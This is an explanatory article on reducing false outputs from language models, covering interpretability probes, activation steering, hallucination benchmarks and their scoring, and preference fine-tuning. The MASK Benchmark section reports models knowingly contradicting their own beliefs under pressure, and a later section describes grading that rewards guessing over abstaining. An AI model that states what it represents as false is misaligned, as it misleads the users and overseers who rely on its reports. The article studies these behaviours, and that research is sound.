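# Steerability and interpretability in reducing false outputs from language models

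## What do steerability, interpretability and false output mean?

Language models are programs that write text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and all of these sometimes produce false outputs, which are statements that are untrue or that go beyond the source the user supplied, whatever the cause. Developers have two broad ways of dealing with this. They can change what the model writes, or find out why it writes it. Steerability is how far and how reliably someone can move a model's outputs in a chosen direction, by any means. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the output.

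In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Norlandia does not exist. A model can make up a capital, abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know"), or point out that there is no such country, which is the most useful reply. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call an answer truthful if it asserts nothing false, so abstaining and correcting the question both qualify. A model that replied "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful by this standard, so they scored informativeness separately.

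Which reply a model gives depends heavily on how the question is worded. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of real names and technical terms into more than 60,000 new ones, discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated the invented term as real 6% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 42% of the time when asked what it means. Of 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen checked by hand, 17% still contained a false claim about something related.

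A hallucination is a plausible false output that the model presents as fact, such as a made-up capital for Norlandia. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses much the same definition, but researchers often use the term more loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. Under a loose definition, a detector that mostly flags answers like "I'm not sure, but maybe..." can be mistaken for a detector of hallucinations.

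### How a model produces an answer, and how people read or change it

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. Nobody labels the sentences true or false at this stage.

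Activations are the numbers that the model computes from its weights and the text in front of it, so they differ for every text. The computation runs through a stack of layers, 26 in Gemma 2-2B. For each word or word-piece, the model passes a list of numbers (a vector) from one layer to the next. In Gemma 2-2B the list has 2,304 entries. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result:

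*stream after layer n = initial encoding of the word + output of layer 1 + ... + output of layer n*

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to an information highway that doubles as shared memory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the addition lets researchers split the computation into the contributions of separate components. The model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next word.

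To read the stream, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. They might record the vector for fifty questions about invented places and fifty about real ones, then fit a weighted sum of the 2,304 entries that is high for one group and low for the other. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high value does not show what the probe has detected, because the wording of the questions may also differ between the groups. To address this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares every probe with a baseline that uses only the question text. Researchers can also read activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.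 People or other models then have to work out what each feature represents.

Activation steering acts on the same vector. A common recipe starts from the mean difference, the average activation on one class of texts minus the average on another. This becomes the steering vector *v*, and while the model writes, the researcher replaces each activation *h* with

*h′ = h + αv*

where α sets the strength. With only two entries instead of 2,304, if one class averaged (5, 1) and the other (2, 1), *v* would be (3, 0), and adding it would push up the first entry and leave the second alone. The weights do not change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

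The easiest way to steer a model is prompting, which means putting an instruction in its input text. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, for instance on examples of good answers, or on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better (preference fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends heavily on the scoring rule, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual rules reward guessing.

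### Why models state falsehoods, and which remedy each cause calls for

Some facts are missing from a model's weights. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model can't work out a birthday from other training text. They prove that for arbitrary facts like this, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The intuition, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the number of things seen once is a good guide to how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the training data reasonably well, and it need not hold for a model that abstains. The remedies are therefore to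 supply the fact, through means such as more training data or retrieving documents at answer time, or to get the model to abstain. Steering alone can at best get the model to abstain.

Models learn other falsehoods from their training data. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror," while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. More pretraining on the same kind of text did not help in 2021, when larger models generally did worse on such questions, though later and larger models have reversed that trend. Reducing these falsehoods requires training towards something other than imitation, and Kalai and colleagues report that training after pretraining does reduce common misconceptions.

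A model can also hold a fact but fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without context. Two of the four were reversed, such as asking who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club rather than where Oasis played theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Across models, such reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The gap is partly due to the strict test, because a fact counts as not known if the model misses even one reversed question. Wikipedia is also among the best-covered sources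 in pretraining, so near-complete encoding of its facts is little evidence that models encode a birthday that appears in one obituary.

Changing the prompt may be enough to correct a false output when the model holds the relevant fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sampled six answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right, and as unknown if none was. When they then altered the prompt, even mildly, the models got 4–24% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear in the original setting, but as the Arctic fox after an instruction to be entirely factual. Adding a line that asked for factual and precise answers regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9–51% of the errors on known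 facts, depending on model and setting, but only about 1–3% of the errors on unknown ones.

Kim and colleagues reach a similar result by rewording a question, varying the instructions and sampling settings, and checking whether any version produces the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of wrong answers were recoverable in this way and 36% were not. Correction methods that rely on the model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected and 4% of the unrecoverable ones. The models rarely declined to answer until the researchers included an instruction inviting "I don't know". The share of confident errors that no variation could change then fell from 36% to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty under at least one wording. This is an encouraging sign that abstention can help when a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

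However, the line between what a model knows and what it doesn't is not sharp. A model that misses an answer under ten wordings of a question might still give it under another. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) also allows for a middle state, in which the right answer is one of several candidates and the model has no clear preference. In that state, intervening on the model's internals without adding outside knowledge might work but seems unlikely to.

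A fourth kind of error involves text that the user has supplied, as when a model summarizes a contract and includes a deadline that is not in it. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024) calls this a closed-domain hallucination, as opposed to an open-domain one, which has no grounding in what the model learned during training. More knowledge in the weights would not fix a closed-domain hallucination, because the needed information is already in the supplied text. One way to encourage the model to keep to that text is to build systems that cite a passage for each claim, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among its research priorities. These errors are easier to check because the reader has the document.

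Finally, a model can state something it represents as false. A truthful model says what is true, while an honest one says what it represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first gave models a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement, then asked them neutral questions about the same point to see what they answered consistently without that pressure. The ten models in their main comparison, all from early 2025 or before, contradicted their own neutral answers in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A model that states what it represents as false needs training or steering towards honesty rather than more facts. Ren and colleagues partially improved honesty with simple methods, including one that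 acts on activations.

Their test infers what a model represents from its answers. The Singapore document aims to read this from the model's internals instead, and concedes that honesty has no workable definition where researchers cannot do so. One reason to want interpretability is that the same wrong sentence can come from any of these causes, which need different remedies. But researchers can also tell causes apart without looking inside the model, as Simhi et al., Calderon et al. and Kim et al. each did by asking questions in different ways. Simhi et al. could also partly distinguish ignorance from misfired knowledge by probing the internals.

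### Control with and without explanation

Researchers use "steerability" in different ways. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, call a model steerable if it reliably meets a wide range of user goals, including rare ones such as "more formal but shorter". They asked models to rewrite texts and plotted the source, the goal and the result as points in a space whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The steering error is the distance from the result to the goal. It consists of miscalibration, which is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and side effects, which are movements at right angles to that direction. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.45, against 0.77 for random results, and side effects made up around 72% of its typical movement. For example, when asked to make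 a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal.

The broader sense matters less when the only goal is accuracy, but an intervention's side effects still matter. For example, a model that has stopped inventing capitals for the fictional country Norlandia may also have stopped naming the capital of Vanuatu. An intervention's specificity is the extent to which it leaves everything except its target unchanged.

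In its funding announcement of May 28, 2021, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said it would develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust" (Anthropic, 2021). A later announcement treated steerability and interpretability as separate lines of work. The interpretability work included reverse engineering small language models, and the work on steerability and robustness included techniques for making models more helpful and harmless. Anthropic also wanted to use tools for looking inside models to be confident that the safeguards worked, which would make interpretability a way to check control over the models.

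Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, link steerability and interpretability more closely. They regard intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability. For example, if a feature really encodes references to Paris, turning it up should produce more references to Paris. That is a sensible test of an explanation. They also observe that most methods aim at either understanding or control, though in principle a method could provide both, only one of them, or neither.

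A bicycle brake can be both controlled and explained, because the rider pulls a lever and anyone can see the cable close the pads on the wheel. The closest equivalent in a language model may be a formatting habit that Galeone and colleagues studied in Gemma 2-2B. The researchers could tell from a single direction in the residual stream whether the model would wrap its output in code markers, and adding that direction removed the markers every time.

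Aspirin gave people control over headaches for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Prompting often gives the same kind of control without understanding. The line that Simhi and colleagues added to the prompt corrected many errors, but with no explanation of what it changed inside the model.

A system can also be interpretable without being steerable. Astronomers can explain and forecast the tides, for example, but cannot hold them back. Galeone and colleagues found something similar with invented names in Gemma. A probe on the model's activations picked them out perfectly, but steering along the directions that detect them worked poorly or backfired. A successful probe is a limited explanation, though, because it locates a signal without showing how the model uses it.

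Some things are neither controlled nor explained, such as a wrong answer that persists however the question is reworded and whose origin in the model nobody has found.

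## How is a reduction in false outputs measured?

A model can avoid every error by never answering, so a count of errors cannot by itself show that it has improved. Tests of short factual answers therefore sort replies into three groups: correct, wrong and withheld. How good a model looks depends on how the test combines the three numbers. Suppose three models each face the same 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
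|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 45 | 22% |
| Model C | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 0 | 5% |

The formulas behind the last three columns come from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

*accuracy = correct / all questions*

*net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions*

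*hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − correct)*

Model A has the highest accuracy, B the best net score and C the lowest hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the easiest to misread, because its denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Model A's rate is 100% because it never abstained when it lacked the answer, although 60% of its answers were right. Model C's rate is 5%, although half of the answers it gives are wrong. Model A may differ from model B only in guessing when it lacks the answer. If B guessed on the 35 questions it declines to answer and got five of them right, it would have the same results as A.

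The real benchmark has a fourth category for partly correct answers. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. The denominator of the hallucination rate includes partly correct answers, but they do not count as wrong.

### The standings in December 2026

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools and are prompted to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. At launch in 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

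The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and fixed ambiguous ones, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion weights, has the third lowest, at 8%.

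Fable 5.2's other two scores imply a hallucination rate of about 57%. It answered 79% of questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it failed to get right gives about 57%. This figure is derived, not published, and because both scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Even at the low end, Fable 5.2, which answered the most questions correctly of any model, gave wrong answers to more than half of the rest.

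The low rates at the other end have different explanations. A model as small as LFM3-1.7B cannot store many obscure facts, so it presumably resembles model C and abstains most of the time, but Gemini 4 Carbon does not. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that its rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Carbon therefore failed to answer at most 55% of questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 4.2% of those, which is at most 2.3% of all questions, or about one in 43.

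The net score can also stay the same while the model's behavior changes. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.2% accuracy, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. These changes canceled out in the net score. The share of questions with a wrong answer rose from about 22% to 24%, which someone interested in reducing false outputs would probably call a step backwards.

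Companies also publish hallucination rates from their own tests, which are not comparable with the rates above. OpenAI reports 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the same as Carbon's rate, but on a different, internal benchmark. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch post first gave 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again within about a day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact setup. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the accompanying documentation does not even give the number of test items.

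All these scores come from asking each question once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that the net score hardly changed over ten repetitions, but the net score can stay stable while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The top score is 92.4%. This standard is demanding because a model that is right 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred attempts without an error.

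### Why models guess, and when guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace false outputs to two stages, pretraining and the tests that developers try to do well on afterwards. Their argument about pretraining starts from a task that seems easier than writing. Suppose someone shows a model a mixture of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the same source as its training text, and half picked at random from all the plausible false ones. The model has to sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

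*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often such statements really occur. For birthdays, *V/E* is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The proof covers the two mistakes the classifier can make. It can label a false statement valid, which by definition means that the model gives that statement a probability above the cutoff and will sometimes write it. Or it can label a true statement invalid because the model gives it too low a probability. A calibrated model must still assign the right total probability to statements below the cutoff, and the few true ones there cannot account for all of it, so most of it goes to false ones. Both kinds of mistake therefore lead to false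 statements when the model writes. The factor of 2 arises because each half of the mixture contributes only half of the classifier's mistakes.

This explains why clean training data would not be enough to prevent false outputs. If nothing in the text distinguishes the right birthday from the wrong ones, the model can't reliably tell them apart, so it writes wrong ones. It also makes errors when there is a pattern but it fits that pattern poorly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells out the word and finds one.

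The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If a model gave systematically too much or too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would make that adjustment. A finished product need not stay calibrated in this sense. For example, a database of answers with a calculator attached never hallucinates if it returns "I don't know" for everything else.

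Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations through the later stages of training to how benchmarks are graded. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Under this grading, model A scores higher than model B because it gives five more right answers, even though it also gives 30 more wrong ones. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

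Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. If the model has probability *q* of being right, the expected score from answering is

*q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)*

This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to 3, and 90% to 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely right than wrong.

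That is lenient for some uses. A lawyer would want a much higher threshold than someone checking a trivia answer. By June 2026, according to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations that AI had made up, and one sanctions order exceeded $110,000. In the example above, model B's score is 55 − 10 × penalty, so B is worth consulting only while the penalty is below 5.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about 85%. Above that, a model that never answers scores higher. Model C has a hallucination rate of only 5%, but it is never the best choice, because A or B scores higher at low penalties and a model that never answers scores higher at high ones.

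Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, since a few specialized hallucination tests would have little influence among all the others. The overall index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models now includes such a penalty, giving a 10% weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Model A would earn 6.0 points from these two components, B 9.4 and C 5.2, so B would lose more than a third of its points if it guessed instead of abstaining. The company's version of a legal benchmark is stricter, giving zero to any piece of work that contains a material hallucination. Developers can also turn such scoring rules into training rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does.

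A model may not apply the confidence threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version of Kalai and colleagues' proposal, in which abstaining earns *t* points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The break-even confidence is still *t*. Four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than if they had always abstained.

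Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it. Without the line, individual models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of items, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

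To check whether the models did not know how likely they were to be right, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. These small models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The frontier models did respond to the threshold, but the result is a good reason to distrust any evaluation that reports only how often a model abstains.

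### Misconceptions, long answers and automatic judges

Most of the questions above have short answers that few people know. TruthfulQA instead uses 817 questions, like the one about the smashed mirror, that people often get wrong because of a myth or misconception. Its main score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

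Researchers still use TruthfulQA, especially to test steering, but it has become less reliable. Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the test partly measures the faults of one old model. The questions have also been public for five years, so newer models probably saw them in training. The original multiple-choice version is popular because it needs no judge, but Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that a few simple rules could pick the right option about 80% of the time without using the question, because the right options tend to differ from the wrong ones in form. Lin and colleagues have since released a version that avoids this flaw. A gain on the original version may have little to do with truth, and even a real gain shows only that a model repeats fewer myths, not that it will stop inventing details such as birthdays.

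A long answer can mix true and false claims, so it can't be graded simply as right or wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits biographies into individual claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's was 58% at the time. The score doesn't measure how much the model left out. A biography with twenty claims, fifteen of them supported, scores 75%, but it would score 100% if it were cut to four supported claims.

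Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They look up each claim with Google Search and combine precision, the share of claims that have support, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number *K* that a reader would want, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score is

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

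With *K* = 20, the longer biography scores 0.75 and the short one 0.33. The choice of *K* plays much the same role as the penalty for wrong answers because it sets how much completeness counts, and no value is neutral. Both methods score claims one at a time, so they can miss text that is misleading as a whole. They also mark a true claim as unsupported if the reference source doesn't mention it.

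At this scale, another language model usually decides whether an answer matches the reference. These judges are usually accurate but make mistakes. Moon compared three judges, two language models and a program that looked for matching text, with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. The language models agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of the replies, and the program agreed on 83.8%. The choice of judge also changed two of Moon's main statistical conclusions. Human raters make mistakes too. Wei and colleagues found that their automatic checker agreed with paid human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When they examined 100 of the disagreements more closely, they sided with the checker on 76.

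A judge that errs on 3% of replies is accurate enough to compare models A and B. It is much less adequate for a model that is wrong on 2% of questions, because the judge may make more mistakes than the model. Artificial Analysis uses a newer judge than any of Moon's, and it may be more accurate, but lower hallucination rates are generally harder to measure.

### Testing a probe and testing an intervention

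Interpretability research often produces something other than model outputs to test, such as a probe for wrong answers. Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, which measures only ranking, and by calibration, which measures how closely its probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%. The expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and actual frequency across the groups.

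AUROC and calibration are largely independent. A probe that assigns a 91% chance of error to every wrong answer and 90% to every right one has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is very poorly calibrated. A probe that assigns the average error rate to every answer is perfectly calibrated on average but has an AUROC of 0.5.

Probe accuracy and calibration do not measure how many false outputs a model produces. Even a perfect probe doesn't reduce errors if nobody acts on its results, and a model's stated confidence can go unused in much the same way. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers told models about increasingly severe penalties for errors. The models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but they failed to abstain when that confidence implied they should.

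Withholding the answers a probe flags can raise or lower the net score, even at the same AUROC, depending on the model's accuracy and the penalty for wrong answers. For example, a probe might flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Applied to model A, it withholds 32 wrong answers and six right ones, which raises the net score from 20 to 46. Applied to a better model that gets 95 questions right and five wrong, it withholds four wrong answers and about ten right ones, which lowers the net score from 90 to 84.5. If the penalty were 9 instead of 1, withholding those same answers would raise the better model's score from 50 to 76.5.

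Measuring the effect of an intervention, such as steering or fine-tuning, requires comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after. The most informative figures are the share of wrong answers that the intervention corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, since a rise from 60% to 64% on 100 questions could mean four corrections and no new errors, or 24 corrections and 20 new errors. Abstentions need a separate count because replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" is a different kind of improvement from correcting it, and a model that has only become more cautious will also withhold answers it used to get right.

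To check that an intervention is specific, researchers also need to test it on material it should not affect, such as arithmetic, fluent writing or questions on other subjects. Steering studies find side effects on such material, so a report of fewer errors on one benchmark is incomplete without these tests.

It is therefore hard to compare a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 to a steering method that corrects 20% of errors. Bhalla and colleagues propose judging both interpretability methods and steering by intervention. They treat an explanation as a translation of the activations into readable features. They then change a feature, translate the result back into activations, and let the model continue writing. The intervention success rate is how often the intended change appears in the text. They also report coherence, a rating of whether the text is still grammatical, consistent and relevant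 to the prompt, because a strong enough intervention can force almost any word into the output.

Bhalla and colleagues tried this on four small models with 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco. The probes identified their topics with 100% accuracy on held-out text, but steering with them took large edits to make a model bring the topic up. The researchers suggest that the probes had often learned accidental features of the training examples. Wrong labels were a problem for sparse autoencoders. For example, a feature labeled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans. The best of these methods were "lenses", which translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary. They succeeded about 50–60% of the time while keeping the text close to its normal coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination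 of success and coherence than any of these methods.

The same test can be applied to false outputs, although checking whether an output is true is much harder than checking whether it contains the word "yoga". An output about spotting "a yoga class in a tree" counts as a success on the yoga test. If a direction in the activations controls whether a model's outputs are true, pushing along it should correct errors without spoiling right answers. The result is better evidence of whether an explanation is useful than of whether it is correct. When the push fails, the probe may have detected the wrong thing, or it may have detected the right thing at a point where the model no longer uses it. A push that makes the model abstain more will also reduce false outputs, even if the direction has nothing to do with truth.

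## How does fine-tuning teach a model to state fewer falsehoods?

To fine-tune a model, developers only need examples of what it should write. They can control its output without finding out where it stores a fact or why it got one wrong. The hard part is choosing the examples, because training a model on true statements can make it less truthful.

### Learning from better and worse answers

One alternative is to have a model write several answers and train it to prefer the more accurate ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's small Llama models. They had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography, so the researchers scored the answers automatically, in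 two ways.

The first is FActScore, with Wikipedia as the reference. The second uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a biography into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores either 0.7, the share of the most common answer, or 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the chance that two random answers agree. The biography's score is the average over its claims. A claim gets the same score whichever year the biography gives, so the method favors biographies that raise topics on which Llama 1 answers consistently.

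The researchers then paired up the answers to each prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as better. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 288 people yield almost 13,000, minus any ties. The model learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss:

*loss = −log σ( β log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )*

Here π(better) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the better answer, and π₀(better) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before training. The first logarithm starts at zero and grows as the better answer becomes more likely. The second does the same for the worse answer. The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of ranking the pair correctly. The constant β controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy.

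Suppose Wikipedia supports 16 of the 20 claims in one biography and 12 of 20 in another. Before training, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training makes the better biography 20 times as likely and the worse one a twentieth as likely, the logarithms become 3.0 and −3.0. With β = 0.1, the loss is then −log σ(0.6) = 0.44, and the algorithm keeps widening the gap, though less strongly. With β = 0.5, the same change would bring the loss down to 0.05, so moving the model further from the copy could reduce it only slightly.

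The loss doesn't include the scores, so a pair scored 16 and 12 counts the same as a pair scored 16 and 15. The loss can also fall without the better answer becoming more likely. If the better biography became half as likely and the worse one 800 times less likely, the loss would again be 0.44. DPO only moves probability between kinds of answers, so whether the model becomes more accurate depends on how the better answers differ from the worse ones.

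Tian and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B, trained on the Wikipedia scores, made 53% fewer factual errors on biographies and 50% fewer on medical questions than Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own chat version. Their detailed results match the medical figure, with the share of false claims falling from 38.1% to 19.1%. On biographies, however, the share fell 47%, from 22.6% to 12.0%, while the number of false claims per biography fell 56%. The gains were smaller when they applied the method to Llama 2 Chat itself, with the share of false claims falling by about a fifth on biographies and an eighth on medical questions.

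They also compared DPO with two methods that leave the weights alone. Inference-time intervention is a form of activation steering. Decoding by contrasting layers favors words that gain support between the model's earlier and later layers. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct for Llama 2 7B:

| | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all sampled answers | 68.7 | 62.7 |
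| The same, plus contrasting layers | 68.4 | 62.7 |
| The same, plus inference-time intervention | 71.2 | 69.0 |
| DPO with confidence scores | 78.3 | 70.6 |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 88.0 | 80.9 |

The steering method used labels from the same Wikipedia checker, so better information doesn't explain why DPO did better. Combining the methods can also help. Contrasting the layers of a model already trained with Wikipedia-scored DPO raised accuracy in three of four cases.

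The same kind of checker supplied both the training scores and the results, so the gain might be specific to that checker. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check a small sample of 25 answers per model. For Llama 1, the share they rated correct rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. But GPT-4 found the Wikipedia-scored model more fluent than the ordinary fine-tuned model in only 33 of 100 comparisons, compared with 75 to 80 for the confidence-scored versions.

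### Why true examples can produce false outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by people or stronger models, and these answers often contain facts the model has not learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly under ten different prompts, even with random sampling. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

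The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A straight line fits the results well:

*accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known − 8.3 × unknown*

Here *known* is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and *unknown* is the same share for unknown examples. If the set is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6%, and learning both halves gives 36.4%. When the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly if they stopped early, but only 55.8% if they continued until it had learned the whole set. Stopping early is therefore an easy remedy. Training only on the best-known facts led to lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts that the model got right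 only some of the time (43.6%).

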